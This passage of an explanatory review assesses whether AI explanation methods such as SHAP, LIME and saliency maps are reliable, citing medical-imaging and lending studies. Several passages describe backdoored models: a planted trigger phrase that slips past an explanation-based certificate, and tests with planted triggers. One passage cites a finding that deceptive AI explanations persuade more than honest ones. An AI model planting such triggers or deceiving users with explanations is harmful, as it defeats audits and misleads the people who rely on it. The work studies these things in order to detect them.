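Only the model in the first row keeps its certificate. The model in the second row fails on its profile because data is scarce, and the third fails on its coverage because of drift (the change in topics). The researchers conclude that neither check can replace the other, and they found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about the climate.

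Part of that pattern follows from the set-up. $S$ depends on the model's weights, which don't change when the same model is tested on messages from a later month, so drift couldn't have affected it. Coverage can stay stable with scarce data because the method can compensate for a weaker model by giving larger sets of labels. No such adjustment applies to accuracy, which fell by 14 points between the first row and the second. A developer who looked at accuracy would have noticed the problem without checking the explanation.

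Compression is a better reason to run the second check. When the team deleted the smallest 70% of a model's weights, as someone might do to run it on a weak device, $S$ rose to 0.26 while coverage stayed at its limit of 88%. A bank that sends out reasons for its decisions would want to know about that change even if the model's predictions were still good enough.

The staged attack is less encouraging than the researchers suggest. $S$ rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attacker planted the phrase in more messages, and it tracked his success much better than accuracy or coverage did. But 0.18 is below the limit of 0.20, so the captured model would have kept its certificate. A stricter limit would have caught it, but would also have failed an ordinary model trained on 2,400 clean messages, which had the same $S$. The phrase accounted for half of the twenty features whose importance had grown the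 most, so an auditor who read that list would have had a better chance of noticing the attack than one who checked only $S$.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A high accuracy score doesn't show why a model makes its predictions, and explanations may not show it either. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image networks and checked whether explanations revealed them. The networks estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. For instance, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag.

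To check whether a network used a shortcut, the researchers added the tag to images that the network had put in other classes. A network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for each of the three shortcuts.

Saliency maps of tagged hand X-rays usually highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. Their similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a network that ignored the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network uses it. The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

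The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. One of the methods, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the tester has named in advance, such as stripes. These are the median ratings of the faulty network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

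| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when warned. "Ineffective" may be slightly too strong, because people who saw explanations were less keen on the faulty network than people who saw none. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad also gave a sound network a 4. But a developer who is lukewarm about a network may still release it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure, which it applies to every type of explanation, and concludes more hopefully that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

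This result is compatible with the success of DeGrave and colleagues. They had already seen their networks fail on outside data, they knew of earlier work on text in X-rays, and they looked at images that contained the letters. They confirmed their suspicion by editing the images, which requires no explanation method. An explanation can add the initial suspicion, but Adebayo and colleagues found explanations least dependable for that purpose.

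A plausible heat map can also lead people to drop a justified suspicion about a model. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the highlighted areas matched those that radiologists consider important, but the researchers still found that bias in the data had affected their results.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists

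In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured how well heat maps locate what a network has found. They tested seven methods on ten kinds of finding, from fluid around the lungs to pacemakers and other devices. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and other radiologists outlined it separately to show how well people agree. The comparison used only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding.

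Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference was 27% worse than the radiologists', and its most highlighted point fell inside the outlined area 29% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% worse. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, including consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56% better.

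A high score can reveal little about which part of an image a network used. The network detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, one of its best, but Grad-CAM's most highlighted point lay on the device only 36% of the time. Either the network used something else in the image, or it used the device and Grad-CAM pointed to the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Their test measures plausibility, so a map that faithfully showed the network relying on a shortcut would also have failed.

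A radiologist therefore shouldn't treat the location of a highlight as proof of how good the network is. For a given finding, though, the maps tended to be better located when the network was more confident.

### When an outside test is cheaper

A simple test on another dataset gave the first sign of trouble with the COVID-19 networks. Such a test can be small. If a network's true AUC at a new hospital is 0.76, then 50 X-rays with the disease and 50 without would usually give an estimate between about 0.67 and 0.85, which is far enough below 0.99 to stop a release. The test needs reliable diagnoses for those 100 patients but hardly any computing. To see what their networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues used, among other methods, one that redraws a negative X-ray as a positive one. That method took about a week of training on a graphics processor for each network.

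Developers can sometimes find a shortcut earlier, by testing the data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of them can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The classifiers detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covers only properties that someone has thought of, and one of the three datasets that passed it supplied the positive X-rays for the Spanish networks that failed elsewhere.

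An outside test is best at finding shortcuts that work only at one source, and it will miss a shortcut that works just as well in the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had never seen. If men are more likely to have the disease in both places, a network can score higher at both by recognising men. Some of the 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts, and the team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. An outside test will also miss a planted trigger that is absent from the new data, and so would a clinical trial in which the trigger never appeared. A lender can't run a full outside test because it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

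An outside test that finds a problem doesn't identify its cause. The developers still have to work out whether the letters, the scanner or the mix of patients is responsible, and a saliency map may save them time. This suggests testing outside first and explaining afterwards, and relying on explanations alone only for faults that an outside test can't reach. But nobody in these studies compared the two approaches with equal resources. Adebayo and colleagues had no group that received outside test results, and DeGrave and colleagues already knew their outside test results when they turned to the maps.

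A fair comparison could work like this:

1. Train 80 networks: 20 sound ones, 20 with a shortcut found only in the training hospital, 20 with a shortcut that also works elsewhere, and 20 with a trigger that is absent from all the test data. Make some of the shortcuts hard to see.
2. Give every network to three teams with the same budget. One may buy outside data, one may use explanation methods, and one may divide its money between them. Don't tell any of them what the faults are.
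3. Ask each team which networks it would release and what is wrong with the others.
4. Count the faults each team caught, the sound networks it rejected and the cost per fault.

If the team with both tools caught no more faults than the team with only outside data, a good score on outside data would be about as much assurance as a developer could get. If the team with both tools caught more of the shortcuts that work everywhere, the explanations would have been worth using. All three teams would probably miss the third kind of fault, unless one of them thought to try inputs that no patient had yet produced.

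## Whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation that fails to reveal a shortcut to a developer might still help a doctor or loan officer decide a single case. The argument from instability assumes that people act on what an explanation contains. If they ignored the details, changes in those details would do little harm, but there would also be little reason to show them.

### The standard experiment

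Researchers usually test whether explanations help by giving people cases with known answers. Some people decide alone, some see an AI's prediction, and some see the prediction with an explanation. The AI has to be wrong on some cases, because otherwise the test can't distinguish an explanation that helps people judge the AI's advice from one that simply persuades them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that used only correct advice, so it can't make this distinction.

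A good explanation reduces over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) without increasing under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The most informative cases are when a person's first answer differs from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sorts these cases by whether the person switched and whether switching was right.

Explanations can raise overall accuracy without making people better at spotting the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If an AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, explanations would add about 3.8 right decisions and lose about 0.5 at those rates. Accuracy would rise by about 3 points because people accepted the AI's advice more often, and a notice telling them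 to trust the AI could have the same effect.

Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for that person to follow the AI, even though its advice will in rare cases be wrong. But hospitals and banks often keep a person in the process to catch the AI's errors, and the relevant measure there is how often that person rejects wrong advice.

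### Doctors and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points:

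| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the model was biased, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave them less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see that the model was relying on this information, but seeing it didn't restore their accuracy. A more faithful or more stable heat map would not obviously have helped them.

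### Results pooled across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

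The people's own ability did matter. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

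*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled studies that compared people who saw predictions and explanations with people who saw only predictions. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points. The studies with the lowest risk of bias found a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, while those with the highest risk found 0.28. The gain didn't differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

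These averages combine results from good and bad explanations. Haag could not test whether valid explanations helped more, because too few studies reported usable measures of validity.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis to see whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the margin of error included zero.

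This may be the most useful lead in the pooled evidence, since feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. But it is only a correlation. Just 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and no experiment varied feedback alone. Feedback also arrives much more slowly in lending than in radiology.

### Recent experiments in medicine and lending

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate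 than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Their figures for how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's support this only in part:

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
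| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short answer, although step-by-step reasoning compares well with the list of five. They accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning closely. The bottom row is based on very few cases, since the model made only four errors in the step-by-step version.

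Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer persisted in an analysis that adjusted for this difference, but there was no significant effect in cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit. Its system explained its diagnoses with the features that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles. Among 76 dermatologists, accuracy averaged over the two diagnoses was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain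 may come from seeing the images twice.

Saliency maps did less well in an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists as one of eight at low risk of bias. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The additional gain from the map was not statistically significant.

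The evidence on lending is thinner and mostly concerns simulated decisions. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, fuller explanations made people worse at judging credit decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) had people judge loan applications alone, then again with AI advice, and compared a dashboard of explanations with a chatbot that discussed them. The chatbot improved understanding and trust but also risked more over-reliance. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) is closer to the test a bank needs, because it compares Shapley values, examples, rules and counterfactuals both when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. But each participant judged only eight applications after the practice session, and so saw very few wrong recommendations.

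### When the explanation is wrong or changes

Few experiments deliberately vary the quality of an explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed a person's age from a photograph with the help of a model. Some saw a good heat map, some a misleading one and some a random one. They rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. The study measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction, and guesses were not significantly further from it when the maps were faulty. But the margins of error were wide, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

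*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that unfaithful explanations lowered users' trust in a moderately accurate model, but faithful ones did not. Adding an explanation lowered trust in a very accurate model and made no difference to trust in a very inaccurate model.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested how faulty explanations affect treatment. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients. Their average error was 0.89 units when they saw the AI's recommended dose with a proper explanation and 1.01 units when they saw the dose alone, but the difference was not significant. For ten cases, the team then shuffled the explanations' scores among the features without telling the clinicians. The benefit, which combined accuracy with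 confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior doctors. With only eight clinicians and ten cases, the result tentatively suggests that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation.

He and colleagues constrained the "proper" explanations to agree with medical knowledge, for instance by requiring a rise in blood sugar to count towards more insulin. If the model had learned the opposite, the constraint would hide its error from the doctor. The experiment therefore shows the value of plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model.

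Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested this by having people judge news headlines and trivia, and its title states the main finding. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people agreed with the answer less often, but still 69.7% of the time.

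That experiment comes closest to Alice's problem, though still not very close. Its contradictions were within a single explanation, whereas Alice's two lists came from separate runs. It also included no right answers with inconsistent explanations. This is a serious gap because an unstable method gives changing reasons for right predictions too, and people who notice the change might reject good advice along with bad.

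None of these experiments showed people the same prediction twice with different reasons. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked people how they felt about there being many equally good models, but left out explanations to keep the experiment simple. The argument from instability therefore depends on an effect that researchers have barely measured.

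The indirect evidence suggests two different harms. Most people see only one explanation, and a random one seems to reduce their trust in the model only slightly, so they would probably act on an unstable explanation without noticing the instability. People who did see the reasons change might become more cautious, but this would help only if they were more cautious about wrong predictions than about right ones.

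### Experts, lay users and developers

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice, and counted how often people switched:

| Explanation and user | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
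| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience followed the text almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people were harder to persuade and better at telling whether the AI was right, but only with text. The researchers did not test these differences statistically.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much the person knows about the task. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew how to solve a problem were most accurate when they saw only the AI's answer, while people who did not know how did much better with an explanation. Lay people may similarly gain from explanations of medical text. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* found that they interpreted radiology reports more accurately when the AI explained its prediction.

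In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees feared that AI would give confident wrong answers that were hard to detect. One surgeon thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer.

Clinicians nevertheless want explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians who treat heart disease mostly liked SHAP for a quick overview. Eight wanted it combined with other types of explanation, such as counterfactuals when a prediction seemed doubtful. Five said trust would come only with continued use. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules all raised clinicians' ratings of their own trust and understanding.

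Such ratings are poor evidence of usefulness. In He and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without AI to 8.49 with explanations. Senior clinicians became more confident too, although their doses barely improved in accuracy.

Explanations may help developers debug models without helping doctors, so a null result among doctors is weak evidence about debugging. Direct evidence on developers is scarce. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, about half the participants had trained a model, and explanations rarely led participants to reject a faulty network.

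### Interfaces that discourage over-reliance

The usual interface gives only reasons supporting the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also tested explanations that gave reasons for and against the answer. These produced the best combination of high accuracy and low trust in wrong answers.

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) uses model multiplicity for the same purpose. When two good models disagree about a case, the interface can show the reasons behind both predictions. In the study, people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were fake, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Seeing the opposing explanation reduced over-reliance and lowered trust, without reducing overall accuracy. A bank could similarly show its loan officers when equally good models disagree, but this disagreement would be harder to include in a refusal letter to an applicant.

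Other designs get people to think or check for themselves. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person was likely to make. These improved people's own skill at recommending exercise without making their decisions less accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and that people who clicked the links were more accurate. However, people seemed slightly less likely to click when they also had an explanation, perhaps because it made checking seem unnecessary.

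*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting reasons only when a user's trust is low, so that the reasons don't reinforce trust that is already too high. Any such design should be tested with both correct and incorrect advice, because an interface that makes people doubt everything will also reduce over-reliance.

### Untrained users and poor methods

Defenders of explanations can reply that these results reflect inexperienced users and poor methods. The evidence on feedback supports the point about users, as does the design of most experiments, which give people a short session, a few dozen cases and no chance to learn from mistakes. But training doesn't guarantee that people will look at the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital gave nurses an hour of training on a system that explained their rosters with SHAP. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly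 viewed the explanations, and nobody tested whether they understood them.

The complaint about methods also has some merit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments by estimating how much an explanation could add to what people already knew. In one, on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation helped. In the other, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little that people didn't already know, so even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that provide it.

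So explanations may still help despite the poor averages, but an institution can't assume that its own will, because the results depend on its method, its staff and the training it can afford. Jabbour and colleagues tested commonly used explanations on working clinicians, which is close to what a hospital would get if it switched them on and did nothing else.

### A trial for one product

Suppose a hospital is considering software that diagnoses pneumonia from patients' records and gives three reasons from SHAP. It could find out whether the reasons help, and whether their instability matters, as follows:

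1. Choose 50 stored cases in which the three reasons change between runs. The software should be right about 40 and wrong about 10, according to a panel of specialists.
2. Randomly assign doctors to four groups. One sees only the prediction. The others also see the reasons from a single run, the reasons averaged over enough runs to be stable, or two runs side by side that disagree.
3. Give all the doctors the training they would receive in practice.
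4. Have each doctor make a diagnosis before seeing the software's output and another afterwards.
5. Count how often each group rejects wrong predictions and how often it rejects right ones.

The trial would not need to be enormous. Suppose doctors who see only the prediction reject 40% of wrong ones, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Each group then needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{0.1^2}\approx 384$$

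decisions about wrong predictions. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. With ten wrong predictions per doctor and a correlation of 0.05 between one doctor's decisions, the number rises by a factor of 1.45 to 557, or 56 doctors per group. The whole trial would need 224 doctors, about half as many as Jabbour and colleagues recruited.

If the single-run group rejected more wrong predictions than the prediction-only group, and hardly any more right ones, the explanations would be worth showing despite their instability. A better result in the averaged group than in the single-run group would show how much the instability harms doctors' decisions. If those two groups did equally well, the hospital would have little reason to pay for more runs. If doctors who saw two conflicting explanations rejected right and wrong predictions alike, showing them the instability would only have made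 them distrust the software.

A bank would need a different trial for its refusal letters, because applicants don't decide whether to accept the model's prediction. It would have to send some applicants reasons from a single run and others reasons from an average of several runs, then track what they changed and whether their next application succeeded.

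## What evidence would show a method is reliable enough

Trials with users are expensive, so it makes sense to use cheaper tests first to rule out methods whose output has nothing to do with the model. Most of these tests, however, prove less than their names suggest.

### Whether the explanation depends on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. They tested this as follows:

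1. Compute a saliency map for a trained network.
2. Randomise the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output end.
3. Compute the map again after each step and compare it with the original.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, as if each scan had been given another patient's diagnosis. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

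Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. Such maps look convincing because the outlines usually include the object.

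Failing the check doesn't always discredit a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that if a handwritten digit is the only thing in a picture, even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso with a trained network and both photographs with an untrained one, so it passed the check on this task.

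Passing a randomisation check proves even less. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score very well, because any two noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also found that some networks behave much the same after one layer is randomised, so a faithful map should stay similar and will score badly.

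On a suitable task, the check can therefore detect a method that ignores the model, but it can't rank the methods that pass. A program that prints "income, debt, employment" for every applicant would fail, but one that picks three factors at random would pass.

### Removing the features that rank highest

If an explanation is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the prediction a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common scores for faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops after removing the top features, and sufficiency is how far it drops after keeping only those features.

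Testers can't remove a pixel from an image without replacing it with something, such as black, grey or a blur, and the choice affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six explanation methods varied with the replacement. The network may also react to how unusual the altered image looks rather than to the missing information.

*RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR) trains a new network on the altered pictures, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the new network does much worse, the removed pixels held information needed for the task. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the test and applied it to artificial data in which only some features were informative. Accuracy held up until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too. The test takes a lot of computation,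 because its developers retrained the network five times for every method and level of removal.

ROAR can misjudge an explanation when features carry the same information. Suppose a lender's data include a customer's income in both pounds and euros, and an explanation correctly says that the model uses the pounds column. Removing that column and retraining will not reduce accuracy, because the new model will use the euros column, so the explanation will look wrong. ROAR also tests the retrained model, but the lender has to explain the original model's decisions.

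The shape of the removed area can also reveal what the image showed. Removing exactly the pixels of a bird, for example, leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects the results. Their test, ROAD, reduces the leakage and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD give higher scores to blurry maps, so a developer may be able to improve a method's score just by smoothing its output.

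Developers can also optimise directly for the score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that does this for deletion and for insertion, in which the tester restores the top-ranked pixels to an empty picture. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion score as an experiment and then examined the network's internal computation. A high insertion score shows that the chosen pixels are enough to make the network confident when the rest are missing, but not that the network reaches its answer in the same way when given the whole picture.

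### A removal score that runs backwards

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, used a removal test to audit SHAP and LIME on models that classify malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 features each, and their three main models all had an AUC above 0.99. They scored faithfulness, which they call fidelity, as

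$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the model's output after the top $k$ features have been replaced with their averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Under the paper's formula, a score near 1 means that removing the top features barely changes the prediction, but the paper interprets it as a sign of a noticeable shift. If removal cuts the output from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is only 0.11, and if removal has no effect, the score is 1. An explanation that listed only features that don't affect the model's output would therefore get a perfect score.

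For XGBoost, the score was 0.62 whether the team removed 3 features or 82, and they concluded that the measure had stopped working because the model was overconfident. By their formula, a score of 0.62 means that removing three features changed the output by 38% on average, and removing 79 more changed it no further. This would also happen if the model used very few features and the explanations had found them. The team then averaged this score with a stability score to get a single "Trust Score", so naming features that don't matter can raise an explanation's Trust Score.

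Their other main finding is that SHAP gave every feature a score of zero for some predictions that XGBoost made with near certainty. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they can all be zero only if the two are equal. This casts doubt on their interpretation that no feature matters when a prediction is nearly certain. The zeros could instead come from a software fault, or from scores for a class the model hardly ever predicts, since one of the four classes had only three records. Either way, they were right to flag these explanations in the audit, and a bank should check for all-zero scores before it sends out any letters.

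### Models with a known answer

A tester who builds the model can know what it relies on instead of inferring it from removal tests. The easiest way is to run the explanation method on a readable model, such as a GAM, and compare the method's scores with each feature's real contribution. For a black box, the tester can plant a feature that determines the output and check whether the method identifies it.

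*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted triggers and counted how many of the top-ranked features were triggers. With one trigger, LIME and a simple leave-one-out method found it every time, Kernel SHAP found it 97.6% of the time, and a random ranking found it 8.5% of the time. With two triggers, either of which was enough on its own, leave-one-out dropped to 64.0%, while a SHAP variant called S1-SHAP reached 98.8%.

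A small calculation explains the drop. Say the output is 1 if either trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out removes one trigger, sees that the output is still 1 because of the other, and gives both a score of zero. A Shapley value also counts the case in which a trigger arrives first:

$$\phi=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12$$

Loan refusals often have this structure, since an applicant may have two problems that would each have been enough to sink the application.

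Sparse autoencoders, which Barclays' analysts used to label their monitor's warnings, have done worse on tests with known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four designs they tested rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

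We have no such list of features for real language models, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values throughout training. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. For making targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A high score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

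The weakness of all these tests is that the tester knows the answer only for the artificial case. Planted triggers tend to be strong and clean, whereas a bank's model may combine thirty weak signals. The tester also has to add and remove the planted feature to confirm that the model uses it, because a model can learn something else that happens to work. The study of hidden shortcuts in X-rays and dog photographs found that a method that finds a trigger may still be little help to someone who doesn't know there is one.

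### Stability under realistic changes

Two measures from 2026 try to put a number on stability in ordinary use instead of the worst case. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define an Explanation Reliability Index:

$$\text{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small changes. It has separate versions for input noise, duplicated features (such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), model updates, gradual shifts in the data, and consecutive points in time. These versions help distinguish different sources of instability.

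The index has the same problems as other distance measures. If two reasons with nearly equal scores trade places and one drops out of a refusal letter, the index can still be 0.994. The jump in Alice's existing credit lines would, by itself, still leave it at 0.93. Sengupta and colleagues also report that measures such as mutual information were more reliable than SHAP. But mutual information describes how a feature relates to the output across a whole dataset, so a small change to one applicant's data can hardly affect it, and it can't explain why that applicant was refused. The team say the index is meant to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

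*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Stability Score. It averages the cosine similarity of SHAP scores (1 if the scores are in the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common) across pairs of inputs with the same label, such as two positive film reviews.

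A shared label is a poor test of whether two cases are alike. If a bank refuses one applicant entirely because of her debts and another entirely because of his short credit history, faithful explanations of the two refusals have a similarity of 0. If the bank tried to raise that score, its explanations would become less accurate. The team's additional test with paraphrased sentences is more sensible, since a paraphrase should keep the original meaning. The team also acknowledges that any noise in SHAP itself affects the score.

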